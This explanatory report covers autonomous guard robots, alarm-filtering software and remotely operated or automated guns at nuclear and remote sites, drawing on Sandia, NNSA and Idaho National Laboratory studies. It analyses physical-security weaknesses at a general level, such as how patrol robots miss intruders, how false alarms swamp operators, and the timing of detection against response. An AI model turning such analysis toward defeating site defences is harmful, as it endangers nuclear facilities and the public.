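# Autonomous robots as guards at remote and nuclear sites: uses, failures, and plans for stopping them

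## How remote sites are guarded and where robots fit

A guard robot does part of a security guard's work. It may watch a fence, drive a patrol route, check what set off an alarm or, in a few places, carry a gun. Armies, government weapons laboratories and private security firms all use such machines. They look most useful at large or isolated sites that have few people and contain something an attacker would want to steal or break. Nuclear sites are a difficult case because thieves could take material for a weapon, and saboteurs could damage a reactor or its used fuel badly enough to spread radioactivity beyond the site.

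More such sites are coming. The US Army's Janus Program, which aims to put very small reactors ("microreactors") on military bases, awarded up to $2.2 billion to five vendors in August 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Guards for a small reactor cost nearly as much as guards for a big one. *Small Modular Reactor and Microreactor Security-by-Design Lessons Learned* (Evans, 2024), a study from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, estimates that filling one post day and night takes 4 to 4.7 full-time employees, so keeping four responders on duty requires 16 to 19 employees. At a remote site, police and replacements for absent guards also take longer to arrive. A machine that needs no sleep or housing is clearly appealing there, but whether it makes the site any safer depends mostly on timing.

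### Detection, delay and response

A physical protection system is the people, barriers, sensors and procedures that protect a site against theft and sabotage. Sandia's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) gives the system three jobs: detection (noticing an intruder), delay (slowing the intruder) and response (sending a force that stops the intruder). Sandia produced the manual for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear sites in the US.

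Detection requires a sensor to react, the alarm to reach a screen, and a person to judge whether the alarm is real. Whitehead and colleagues do not count an event as detected without that last step. Evans likewise calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probability that the sensor reacts by the probability that the operator correctly works out why. If a sensor catches 95 percent of intruders and the operator reads 80 percent of those alarms correctly, the site detects 76 percent of intruders. A perfect sensor would raise that only to 80 percent with the same operator.

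Walls, doors, locks and distance all delay attackers, but only the delay that remains after detection helps stop an attack. A wall that takes an hour to breach does not help if nobody notices the attackers until they are through it.

Suppose attackers trip an alarm at the outer fence, an operator confirms it, and the remaining barriers will delay them for 8 minutes. A force that needs 5 minutes to hear the call, collect weapons and arrive in sufficient numbers has 3 minutes to spare. A force that needs 40 minutes arrives 32 minutes too late, however skilled or well equipped it is. If the operator spent 4 of the 8 minutes trying to make out a camera picture before confirming the alarm, even the first force would arrive a minute too late.

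Every route to a target has a last point where an alarm still gives responders enough time to arrive. Security engineers call it the critical detection point. Sensors between this point and the target detect an intruder too late for responders to arrive in time, though they may help investigators afterwards. The slower the response, the farther this point is from the target. If responders are 40 minutes away, it may lie outside the fence.

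Off-site forces can take too long to reach remote sites. Evans's main remedy is more barriers, which raise the cost of building the plant. Evans judges that earlier detection and assessment gain relatively little time compared with what an off-site response needs. In the example, a patrol robot that spotted the attackers 2 minutes sooner would give the force 10 minutes to arrive instead of 8. That would be enough for a force 9 minutes away, but not for one 40 minutes away.

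Very large sites are a partial exception, because intruders take time to cross them. Someone walking across 5 kilometres of open desert needs about an hour, so a machine that detects the walker at the outer boundary may give even distant responders time to arrive. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would cross the same ground in 5 minutes, leaving responders much less time.

### The effectiveness formula

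Arriving in time is only half of the response. The responders then have to win. A chapter from a Sandia training course, Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), gives the standard formula:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Interruption means that, before the attackers finish, enough responders arrive to make them stop and fight. Neutralization means that the responders then kill, capture or drive off the attackers. If the chance of interruption is 0.9 and the chance of neutralization after interruption is 0.8, the system's effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so roughly seven in ten such attacks would fail.

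The 0.9 comes from combining the chances of detection along the attackers' route up to the critical detection point. If two layers of sensors before that point have a 0.75 and a 0.6 chance of detecting the attackers, the chance that both miss is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which leaves 0.9. This holds only if the two layers fail independently. If one storm or power cut can blind both, the true figure is lower. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, set out a version of this method for a hand-held programmable calculator.

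Attackers may have many possible routes, and a site's rating is that of its weakest route. If guards have only a 0.5 chance of interrupting attackers on a second route and the same 0.8 chance of defeating them, the whole site rates 0.4. A robot that patrols only the strong side of the site does not change that rating.

The formula also shows why a robot and a guard are not interchangeable. Suppose an operator buys patrol robots, which raise the chance of interruption from 0.9 to 0.98, and pays for them by cutting responders, which lowers the chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6. Effectiveness drops from 0.72 to about 0.59, even though the site now detects more.

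These numbers are unlikely to be accurate to two decimal places. Sandia National Laboratories warns that both factors must describe the same attack. For lack of time, students in the course multiplied the chance of interruption from one computer model by the chance of winning from a cruder one, a shortcut the course slides call "now-discredited". For real US sites, analysts estimate the chance of winning with combat simulations and force-on-force exercises, which are mock attacks. The NRC has run these exercises at power plants since 1991, but after 2028 the plants' owners will run them while NRC staff observe, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

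### The design basis threat and the people who guard against it

A site's chance of defeating an attack depends on who the attackers are, so regulators set a design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The NRC has had such descriptions in its rules since 1979 and expects sites to defend against them with "high assurance". It has one for sabotage and one for theft.

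The eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, the public online text of the US rule as of July 2026, describes attackers who are well trained, possibly by a military, and willing to die. They may come in several groups, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. They may also use vehicle bombs on land or water, or a cyber attack. The insider and cyber threats bear directly on guard robots, which have software, a data connection and maintenance staff. The rule does not mention aircraft. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* pointed out the same gap when the NRC revised the sabotage rule to cover attack by land, water and internet.

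Governments decide how strong to make the imagined attackers partly on the basis of cost. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, describes the procedure. Officials start from intelligence about real groups and discard those that could not or would not attack. They build credible types of attacker from the rest, then adjust these for policy. At this stage they usually assume stronger attackers out of caution, though they may assume weaker ones after weighing costs against benefits. Each government must also set a ceiling on the threats for which the site's operator carries the main responsibility, and the state takes the main responsibility for anything stronger. A private plant can therefore meet its design basis threat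 in full and still be unable to beat a foreign commando unit, which the rules do not require it to do.

Who guards a nuclear site depends on who owns it. At American commercial plants, the guards work for the plant's owner or a private security contractor. Only some are armed responders, who are there to fight off an attack. Others search vehicles, control doors or watch the alarm screens. The US Department of Energy owns the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, and many members of its protective forces work for contractors. Military personnel guard the nuclear weapons on military bases. In Britain, a specialised armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, guards most civil nuclear sites.

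These differences matter for robots because soldiers, police officers and company guards have different powers to detain or shoot someone, and a robot cannot have wider powers than its operator. The rules for private plants may also change. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to replace detailed prescriptions with performance targets. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, this would let owners drop their armed responders and rely on local police.

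### Who senses, who decides and who acts

People use "autonomous" for anything from a radio-controlled car to a machine that picks its own targets, which makes most arguments about guard robots hard to follow. In Sandia slides, Salton and a colleague (2019) describe any machine's activity as a cycle of sensing, perceiving, orienting, deciding and acting. They also distinguish automation from autonomy. In their example, sweating in the heat is automatic because it is a fixed reaction to a condition, while walking into the shade is autonomous because it takes some reasoning about the surroundings.

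For guard work it is enough to ask who does the sensing, the deciding and the acting.

| Mode | Who senses | Who decides | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person, through the machine's cameras | The person | The machine, on command | An operator steers a camera vehicle to a gate |
| Automation | The machine | Nobody at the time; the designers fixed the rule beforehand | The machine | Floodlights come on when a fence sensor trips |
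| Supervised autonomy | The machine | The machine, within limits, while a person can approve or overrule | The machine | A patrol robot steers around a fallen branch and calls the operator when it meets a person |
| Full autonomy | The machine | The machine | The machine | A robot finds, judges and follows an intruder with nobody watching |

Supervised autonomy covers a wide range. Some machines wait for a person's approval before doing anything important (engineers say the person is "in the loop"). Others go ahead unless the person stops them ("on the loop"). The two can look identical when little is happening, but the difference matters when the operator is busy or the machine loses its radio or data connection (a "lost link"). A machine that needs approval then waits, while one that doesn't carries on. Unless its designers made it halt when the link is lost, the second kind is fully autonomous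 in practice until the connection returns.

A single robot can also have different levels of autonomy for different functions. It may choose its own path around obstacles and sound an alarm by a fixed rule, while an operator has full control of its loudspeaker. It therefore makes more sense to grade each function than the robot as a whole.

### What machines do now and what people still do

Machines took over watching for intruders before other guard jobs, with good reason. Whitehead and colleagues rate the chance that guards at fixed posts or on patrol will notice an intrusion as typically low. Fences at nuclear sites have carried electronic sensors for decades. Robot patrols came later, and the best-known example is the unarmed robots that the US government used at its former nuclear test site in Nevada. A patrol robot is in effect a moving sensor, and it should be judged like any other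 sensor, by how often it detects intruders and how often it raises false alarms.

Nuisance alarms have always been the main weakness of automatic surveillance. Animals, wind and snow set off sensors constantly, and an operator who has dismissed dozens of these alarms may also dismiss one caused by an intruder. An old remedy is to raise an alarm only when two different sensors react at nearly the same time. For sensors whose nuisance alarms are unrelated, Whitehead and colleagues calculate the combined hourly rate by multiplying the two sensors' hourly rates by the time window as a fraction of an hour. Two sensors that each give two nuisance alarms an hour, with a one-minute window, produce 2 × 2 × 1/60 of an alarm an hour, or one every 15 hours. The drawback is that an intruder has to evade only one of the sensors to avoid raising an alarm.

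Evans describes a newer Sandia program called deliberate motion analytics, which combines signals from sensors such as radar and video, follows each moving object, and raises an alarm only when the object moves the way an intruder would. Because the program filters out so much noise, each sensor can run at a very sensitive setting. In tests it filtered out hundreds of thousands of nuisance alarms a day, such as those caused by deer and weather, and let none through for periods of one to seven days. These figures don't measure how many real intruders the program would also filter out, which is what a guard force would most want to know. Evans also expects the program to face many regulatory hurdles.

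Such software has so far taken over only the easier part of the operator's judgement. Evans distinguishes detecting that something is there, classifying it as a person or an animal, and identifying who it is. Machines do the first well and increasingly do the second, but judging intent is harder. A person at the fence at night may be a lost hiker, a protester, a contractor on the wrong road or a scout for an attack. A guard finds out by asking, watching the reaction, and knowing what is normal at that gate. The decision to use force depends on that judgement, and humans still mostly make it, even where the gun is on a powered mount and the person aiming it is in another building.

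People also fill in when equipment fails. If a plant loses all its sensors and cameras at once, it must quickly replace them with something at least as good, which in practice can mean armed guards in protected positions watching every stretch of the perimeter. Evans reports that some American plants base their minimum staffing on this case.

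## Unarmed patrol robots

One of the best-documented patrol robots is the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System (MDARS), which the US Army and Navy began developing in the late 1980s. It came in two versions that used the same control software, a battery-powered robot for warehouses and a diesel vehicle for outdoor depots. The outdoor version later patrolled the Nevada site. The indoor version is more useful for understanding how a patrol works, because the Navy engineers who tested it published a frank list of what went wrong. *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot*, by Laird, Everett and colleagues, describes trials at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama, where two robots patrolled a warehouse for much of 1998.

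### One patrol, step by step

At Anniston, engineers wrote a short program for each stretch of aisle, listing the movements the robot should make and the landmarks it should expect. Planning software at the guard post joined these stretches into a route and sent it to the robot by radio. Unless someone had scheduled a particular route, the robot patrolled at random, which made it harder for an intruder to predict where it would be.

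The robot must then track its position (localisation). The indoor robot estimated its position from its own movements and corrected the estimate whenever its sensors detected an expected wall, crate or strip of reflective tape. The outdoor vehicle used differential GPS, according to *Radar Based Intruder Detection For A Robotic Security System*. A receiver at a known spot measures the current error in the satellite signal so that the vehicle can subtract it.

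Landmarks work only if they don't move. Warehouse staff once left some crates 15 to 30 centimetres further from the aisle than usual. The robot steered towards them as if it were off course, then stopped because the next crates, which were in the right place, blocked its path. Another time, a forklift knocked a column about 13 centimetres out of position, along with the reflective marker the robot used as a landmark.

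The robot measured distances with sonar to avoid obstacles, and a touch-sensitive bumper stopped it if it hit something. Cracks in the concrete floor sometimes shook the bumper hard enough to trigger it. The robot then stood still until a guard pressed a button.

The robot detected people with a heat sensor and a microwave motion sensor on a dish that turned once a second. The specification called for detection out to 10 metres, and the sensors worked reliably out to 30. Software scored the readings by the certainty that an intruder was present. After several months, the robot began to report intruders with high certainty in an empty warehouse. The engineers traced the fault to short circuits caused by dust from worn electrical contacts. A high certainty score means only that the readings look like those from an intruder, and a broken sensor can produce such readings too.

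When a robot raises an alarm, a person has to assess it. The MDARS software could handle up to 32 robots. It ranked their alarms by urgency and opened a display for the guard, who could look through the robot's camera, listen through its microphone or drive it with a joystick. The Anniston guards had about two hours of training, which Laird and colleagues considered far too little. Some guards refused to use the system. Others could not find the warehouse on the robot's map until the engineers added the neighbouring buildings and a north arrow.

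Finally, the robot returns to its dock to recharge, where small faults could also end a patrol. If a guard pressed "halt" while a robot was charging, the software never registered that the battery was full, so the robot stayed on the dock. Two robots took turns patrolling and charging, but if the first ran low early, the schedule could not release the second. Both then stayed on their chargers, leaving the warehouse unpatrolled. The engineers rewrote the scheduling software to fix this.

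None of these failures involved an attacker, and most were easy to fix once someone had found the cause. The robots also navigated well overall, getting lost only three times after the guards took over. But a person had to move the crates, free a wheel from a crack or clean the contacts, and at an isolated site that person may be far away.

The indoor version never became a lasting product. The company that made its chassis closed in 2003, and the Army suspended the project that July. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Concerning the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System Program* (2006) found that the development contract had grown from $1.7 million to about $4 million. The report partly upheld a complaint of waste, which the Army disputed. By then the Army had decided to formally end the indoor project, while the outdoor one continued.

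### The Nevada robots

*Design of an Autonomous Exterior Security Robot* (Myers, 1994) describes a system of up to eight outdoor vehicles that would patrol an area 6 kilometres square and detect a crawling person 100 metres away. In 2008 the Army gave the manufacturer a production contract worth up to $40 million, with the first four vehicles going to an ammunition depot at Hawthorne, Nevada. General Dynamics (2008) reported that demonstration vehicles had logged more than 8,000 hours and 28,000 miles there, an average of 3.5 miles an hour, or about walking pace.

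The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons complex, bought three robots for remote parts of the Nevada National Security Site, one in 2009 and two in 2010. The first began work on 30 September 2010, according to the Department of Energy's *HSS Helps Pioneer “Robot” Patrol Technology*, and the NNSA announced it on 4 October. The robots were unarmed and carried radar, a camera and audio equipment. The department denied a website's claim that they carried missiles.

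NNSA's *New Robots Improve Security While Reducing Costs* (2010) reports that the robot could reach 20 miles (32 kilometres) an hour and run continuously for more than half a day without refuelling. It drove random patrols by itself, and an operator in a command centre stepped in when it came across something. Operators learned to start or postpone a patrol, drive the robot manually and talk to people through its loudspeaker.

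The robots also read radio tags to keep track of inventory, gates and locks. In the Anniston inventory trials, the robot sent out a radio signal, each tag replied with a stock number, and a database compared the replies with the expected inventory. The robot read 50 of 52 tags hidden among stacked crates of rifles. In another test, it located 117 tags with an average error of about 15 feet (4.6 metres). Reading tags is a quick way to find a missing crate, but a tag on the outside can't show that the rifles are still inside.

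The NNSA estimated that the robots would save $6 million in construction, mainly on cameras, towers, lights and buried cables, and $1 million a year in guard and maintenance costs. It made these estimates when only one of the three robots was in service. The NNSA did not publish the robots' price with these estimates, so the net saving is unknown. The Department of Energy also expected fewer injuries, because guards and maintenance workers would spend less time in remote areas at night.

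Most of the construction saving came from not installing fixed sensors, which watch one place all the time. A patrol robot watches each place only briefly, so it can miss intruders. If a robot circles a 10-kilometre perimeter at the Hawthorne average speed and detects everyone within 100 metres, an intruder who takes 5 minutes to cross the perimeter has only about a 7 percent chance of being detected. Even at the robot's top speed, the chance is only 29 percent. Patrols work better against slower intrusions. At top speed, the same robot would pass a bunker about three times during an hour-long break-in.

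The NNSA's announcement contains no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show whether the robots improved security as well as cutting costs. *A Pictorial History of the Code 717 Unmanned Systems Group* (Everett, 2016) dates the Navy's work on the outdoor version from 1992 to 2011. Marines in California looked at the vehicle as a possible base guard in January 2014, according to the Marine Corps' *Combat Center Marines first look at unmanned security vehicle* (2014). That March, Robohub's *American nuclear materials storage site guarded by robots* (2014) described the Nevada robots as in use, but it is unclear whether they still are.

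### Robot dogs and other current machines

Many of today's patrol robots walk on four legs, which lets them climb stairs and cross rough ground. Their makers sell similar machines for inspection, where the robot looks for faults such as leaks or overheating equipment, and for security, where it looks for people who should not be there. A good record in inspection is weak evidence that a robot can guard a site. A robot that misses a leak today may find it tomorrow, but an intruder may hide, and may have finished or left by the next patrol.

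Data centres use robots both to patrol and to check equipment. *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, by Jacobs, gives the makers' own 2026 prices as $175,000 to $300,000 for Boston Dynamics' Spot and $165,000 or more for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60. A "handful" of data centres use the Vision 60, mainly to patrol the outer perimeter and send video to guards. Novva, a data-centre company in Utah, uses several Spots, mostly to check equipment and temperatures.

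Boston Dynamics says most customers recover the cost within 18 months. To do that, each robot would have to save about $117,000 to $200,000 a year. Jacobs puts the cost of a human guard at around $150,000 a year, without giving a source, so a robot used only for security would have to save the cost of roughly one guard. Yet Ghost Robotics says its robots assist guards and do not replace them. If the site keeps all its guards, the savings have to come from elsewhere, such as fewer breakdowns or thefts.

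The purchase price is also only part of the cost. Robins Air Force Base in Georgia has spent about $2.35 million to get one Spot and one small drone working, according to *Georgia air force base adopts robot dogs, drones to inspect airplanes* (Kovac, 2026). The base uses the robot to photograph aircraft before and after repairs, although the supplier originally built the model for security. Its battery lasts about 90 minutes, so a site that wanted constant patrols would need at least two robots, or someone to keep changing the batteries.

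There is little public evidence of robots on security patrol at working power reactors. Nuclear News' *DOE saves $1.7M transferring robotics from Portsmouth to Oak Ridge* reports that two companies operated Spot remotely at Sellafield, a British nuclear site, in 2025. The companies thought this might be a first for a licensed nuclear site, but it was a trial of remote operation, not a security patrol. In January 2026, Do, Meece and colleagues still described robots in *iFAN Ecosystem* as "not yet fully operational in standardized nuclear workflows". They built a virtual power plant where developers can test robots before deployment.

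World Nuclear News' *The Nuclear Company launches nuclear-specific security platform* describes NOS Security, a commercial system from 2026 that combines drones, ground robots, sensors, AI monitoring and defences against hacking. The Nuclear Company, an American reactor developer, is using it first for its own construction and development work and plans to offer it to operating plants. The company says it designed the system to align with the NRC's security rules, which does not mean the NRC has approved it. A construction site is an easier place to start because, until fuel arrives, there is no reactor to sabotage and no nuclear material to steal.

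### Why false alarms dominate

Real intrusions are very rare, and harmless events are very common. Even a good detector will therefore produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot encounters 200 harmless events a day, such as animals, blowing rubbish and staff taking an unusual route, and only 1 percent of them raise an alarm. That makes 2 false alarms a day, or 730 a year. Suppose also that there is one real intrusion a year, which the robot detects with probability 0.95. Then

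share of alarms that are real = 0.95 / (730 + 0.95) ≈ 0.0013

or about 1 alarm in 770. A guard who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.9 percent of the time, and would miss every intruder.

Better detection barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the robot caught every intruder, 1 alarm in 731 would be real. Halving the false alarms instead would make it about 1 in 385.

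The NRC's guidance allows for many more alarms than this example. It separates nuisance alarms, which have a known harmless cause, from false alarms, which have no identifiable cause. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) summarises the goal as no more than one of each per zone per day, with zones up to 100 metres long. A conventional perimeter that Sandia sketched for a small reactor has 17 zones, so it could produce 34 alarms a day, or more than 12,000 a year, and still meet the goal. *Deliberate Motion Analytics* (Blemel, 2024) points out that so many alarms also cost money, because the site needs extra people to check them.

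A robot may do more good by checking alarms than by raising them. Suppose that in the example a second robot drives to each alarm, confirms 95 percent of real intruders and correctly clears 99 percent of harmless events. About 7 false alarms a year would remain, and about 1 alarm in 9 would be real, but the two robots together would catch only 90 percent of intruders. These figures assume that the robots' mistakes are unrelated. At 32 kilometres an hour, a robot 2 kilometres away needs nearly 4 minutes to arrive, which could use up nearly half of the 8-minute delay in the earlier example of an attack. A fixed camera that can already see the spot is much faster.

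### Filtering alarms by how things move

Sandia's Deliberate Motion Analytics program filters alarms by movement before they reach a guard. Sandia developed it with the company Management Sciences for fixed sensors, and the published tests used those sensors, not patrol robots. A site might want the program because nuisance alarms can far outnumber real ones. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) reports that one radar displayed about 100 nuisance alarms and one real alarm during a brief shower.

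The program records where and when each sensor reacts and links reactions that could come from the same moving object into a track. Because many links are possible, it keeps several candidate tracks at once and updates their probabilities as new readings arrive. A person walking towards the fence produces a track with a steady direction and a plausible speed, while raindrops and waving grass produce scattered reactions that do not form such a track. The program raises an alarm only when a track shows deliberate movement towards the protected area. A camera then turns to that spot so that a guard can look.

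Deliberate Motion Analytics can require sensors to agree in some conditions and accept a single sensor in others, whereas the older method always required two sensors to react together. If a camera is facing into the sun, for example, the program can rely on the radar.

*Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) reports four trials, including 2022 pilots at two working nuclear plants, D.C. Cook in Michigan and Waterford in Louisiana.

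| Trial | Length | Nuisance alarms before filtering | Nuisance alarms after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two fences, 2015 | 6 months | Over 150,000 | 1 |
| Open desert outside a fence | 28 hours | Over 150,000 | 0 |
| Lakeshore at D.C. Cook | 61 hours | Thousands | None from weather or waves, but too many from wildlife |
| Outside the fence at Waterford | 15 days | Thousands from rain, hundreds from birds | None from rain, less than 1 a day from birds |

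The six-month result is the most convincing, because a system that averaged one nuisance alarm a day would have produced about 180 in that time. The equally good desert result is much weaker evidence, because the test lasted only 28 hours. Even at a true rate of 2.5 nuisance alarms a day, well above the NRC's goal, a test that short would have about a 5 percent chance of recording none. Wildlife is a harder problem than weather, probably because animals actually move from place to place.

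*Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports that in one set of tests outside a fence, the system detected 35 out of 35 slow walkers, 35 out of 35 runners, and the same number of people crawling on hands and knees and on their bellies. A system that detects only 92 percent of intruders would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching 35 in a row, so the testers claim 92 percent detection with 95 percent confidence. The NRC asks for 90 percent at the same confidence in its guidance, which a system can show by succeeding in 30 out of 30 tests. Sandia also ran 576 tests at a mock-up of a small reactor site and reported that the system exceeded the Department of Energy's requirements. In one of the pilots at a plant, however, the system needed a faster sensor to meet those requirements for runners.

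Drones were harder to detect. Over 95 flights, Sandia combined each of three radars with a receiver that picks up drones' radio signals. This raised the share of flights detected from 80 to 88 percent for the best radar and from 23 to 42 percent for the worst. It also cut the noisiest radar's nuisance alarms from 509 a day to 4.

Sandia estimates that a perimeter designed around the program would cost 40 percent less than a conventional one, largely because it needs fewer fences, lights and buried cables. Horowitz lists several NRC requirements from which an American plant might need exemptions before switching to this design, including the rule that it keep a clear zone on both sides of its perimeter barrier. The program can watch in all directions at once, but the NRC would probably still want evidence that it works on each stretch of perimeter, because ground, sunlight and wind vary around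 a site.

The NRC also asked Sandia in 2024 to look for vulnerabilities that the earlier tests had not revealed. This matters because volunteers who follow planned test paths are easier to catch than someone trying to go unnoticed. Sandia planned for teams from several agencies to try to get past the system undetected, and expected to finish the assessment in June 2026. Sandia had not yet tested the software against hacking, because the code was still a development version.

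## Remotely operated guns and automated sentries

Patrol robots and better sensors help guards notice attackers but cannot stop them. A few places have therefore installed guns that can be fired without anyone standing behind them. Israel has put them along its barrier with Gaza, South Korea has tried them on its northern border, and the US government has them at a nuclear weapons plant. A remotely operated weapon is a gun on a powered mount that a person aims and fires from elsewhere. An automated sentry is a fixed weapon that can find and track targets by itself, whether or not a person must approve the shot. The two can have almost identical hardware, so a software change may be enough to turn a remotely operated weapon into an automated sentry.

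### From sensor to shot

With either kind of gun, a sensor first reports movement and the gun's camera turns towards it. A person or software must then judge whether the figure on the screen is an attacker, decide whether to shoot, and keep the gun aimed at a target that may be running. After a shot, the operator needs to see whether the attacker has fallen, surrendered or taken cover, because that affects whether a second shot would be lawful.

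| Step | Remotely operated weapon | Automated sentry that needs approval | Automated sentry that needs no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a possible target | Operator, usually after an alarm | Machine | Machine |
| Judge whether it is an attacker | Operator | Machine suggests, operator confirms | Machine |
| Aim | Operator, sometimes with tracking software | Machine | Machine |
| Decide to fire | Operator | Operator | Machine, unless an operator stops it in time |

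Designers can automate the mechanical steps without changing who gets shot. Software that turns the camera towards an alarm, or holds the gun on a moving target, mainly saves time. Software that outlines likely attackers on the screen can influence the decision to shoot, because the operator sees a person already marked as a target. An operator with three seconds to confirm may trust the outline without checking it.

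The usual argument for letting a sentry fire without an operator's approval is speed. If the last line of sensors is 100 metres from a building, someone running at 5 metres a second covers that distance in 20 seconds. An operator who needs 8 seconds to get a clear picture and 5 more to decide and aim has 7 seconds left to fire. A vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour covers the same distance in 6 seconds, before the operator has a clear picture. An automated sentry might react in time, but so might the operator if a ditch or heavy barrier held up the vehicle for half a minute.

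False alarms are a strong reason to keep requiring human approval before a sentry fires. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier patrol-robot example, a sentry that fired at every alarm would shoot at something harmless twice a day.

### The guns at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons. Some press reports, including American City & County's *Remote Weapons System Deployed At Oak Ridge Nuclear Plant* (a summary of a 2005 newspaper story), mistakenly call it a power plant. Readers could wrongly conclude that a commercial reactor already has such guns.

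Sandia designed the Y-12 system. A guard with a joystick can control several machine guns from up to a mile (1.6 kilometres) away. The guns sit in hard clamshell cases and can be mounted on poles or armoured vehicles. According to American City & County, the system had been tested for three years, and a senior NNSA official, Jerry Paul, called it a "force multiplier", not a replacement for guards.

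A gun like this could raise both factors in the effectiveness formula, because it adds firepower and has no distance to travel. It is attractive for remote sites because, even where responders are 40 minutes away, a gun already overlooking the barrier could open fire as soon as an operator confirmed the attack. But it can't search a building, arrest anyone or follow an attacker round a corner, so responders still have to come. The NNSA's announcement is weak evidence of how well the guns work, since it included no results from mock attacks.

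### Plans for a commercial reactor

The US Department of Energy has been trying to bring remotely operated weapons to ordinary power plants through its Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program, which helps existing reactors run for longer and at lower cost. Security takes up about 20 percent of a nuclear plant's staff (Byrum, 2024, *Physical Security Pathway*). By April 2024 the programme had modelled the weapons for two plants, River Bend in Louisiana and Monticello in Minnesota. It hoped to support deployment at one or more sites by spring 2027. The safety standard for the weapons was still unfinished.

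There is no public sign that any nuclear plant has installed a remotely operated gun. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's *Advanced Security Technologies*, an undated web page, lists deployment at at least one site as a planned accomplishment. The programme's list of reports, *Physical Security*, has entries up to September 2025, and none of them describes an installed weapon. Plants keep the details of their defences secret, so an installation could have gone unannounced. But after years of work on this, the programme would probably want other plants to hear about its first success.

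### The 31 combinations

Much of the public case for putting these guns at reactors comes from a simulation at Idaho National Laboratory, another Department of Energy laboratory. *Dynamic Force-on-Force Modeling Research* (Christian, Prescott and colleagues, 2020) compared every combination of five protections at an imaginary plant: guards at fixed posts, a mobile response force, a generator that fills a room with smoke to slow attackers, and two remotely operated weapons, counted separately. Each protection is either present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 31 without the one that has no protection.

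The laboratory's software, EMRALD, simulates an attack event by event, many times. The time each step takes varies slightly between runs, with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean. Attackers lose time when they come under fire or when a teammate is shot. If the total delay is long enough, the response force arrives before the attackers finish.

The standard formula leaves out this link between shooting and delay. For one attack on the imaginary plant, the chance of interruption was only 0.05 and the chance of defeating the whole team was about 0.106, so the formula gave

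effectiveness = 0.05 × 0.106 ≈ 0.005

which means that the attackers would achieve everything they wanted 99.5 percent of the time. In the event-by-event simulation they did so 79 percent of the time. That is still a very bad result for the defenders, but early shots sometimes gave other responders time to arrive.

The slides in *LWRS Physical Security Pathway* (McCrory, 2020) rank the combinations from best to worst. For protecting the plant, the eight combinations with both guns ranked highest, followed by the sixteen with one gun and then the seven with none. The table gives some examples. For casualties, first place means the fewest responders hit.

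| Protections present | Place for protection | Place for casualties |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 18 |
| Guards, both guns and smoke | 2 | 15 |
| Both guns only | 6 | Among the first 7 |
| One gun only | 22 or 23 | Among the first 7 |
| Guards, response force and smoke | 25 | 31 |
| Guards only | 28 | 29 |
| Response force only | 30 | 9 |
| Smoke only | 31 | Among the first 7 |

A single remotely operated gun did better than guards, a response force and smoke combined. Those three together also had the most casualties. The top seven casualty rankings mean little, because those combinations had no responders for the attackers to hit. A response force alone ranked 9th, with few casualties, but adding smoke dropped it to 27th. This is probably because the force alone usually arrived after the attack was over, while smoke delayed the attackers long enough for a fight.

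Small differences in rank are probably noise. The two guns alone ranked 6th, while the same two guns with a response force ranked 7th, and adding defenders seems unlikely to make the plant less safe.

Cost is the least useful part of the comparison. The slides show it as bars on a relative scale, without dollar amounts, so a plant owner could not use them to work out whether a pair of guns costs less than the guards it might replace.

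The bigger problem is that the imaginary plant's existing defences had a 5 percent chance of interrupting the attack, so almost any gun that could fire early would look like a huge improvement. A real plant that already stops most mock attacks has much less to gain. The comparison also used only one attack scenario, and attackers who knew about the guns would presumably plan around them. The assumptions that Christian and colleagues list allow for the smoke generator breaking down, but not for a fault that disables both guns at once.

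The combinations with "no people" are misleading too, because someone still has to aim the guns, and that person needs a protected room, training and relief. The timings may also depend on the choice of software. In 2025, the Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program compared two commercial attack simulators and found that their results broadly matched on who won but could differ significantly on how long the attackers took.

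The study gives a plausible reason to test remotely operated weapons, since even a crude model shows why a gun already in place beats a force that has to travel. It is not good evidence that two guns could replace a real plant's guards.

### South Korea's border sentries

The best-known automated sentry is the SGR-A1, which the South Korean company Samsung Techwin unveiled in 2006 for the demilitarised zone, the strip of land between North and South Korea. It combines daylight and infrared cameras, tracking software, a loudspeaker and microphone, and a machine gun. It can challenge a person who comes close and listen for a password. In 2010 South Korea's military began testing it at a guard post in the zone.

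Reports conflict on whether the sentry could fire without approval. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2007 that the sentry had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision to fire itself, although a Samsung engineer told the magazine that a human should make it. In 2010 a company spokesman told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the machines could watch automatically but not fire automatically.

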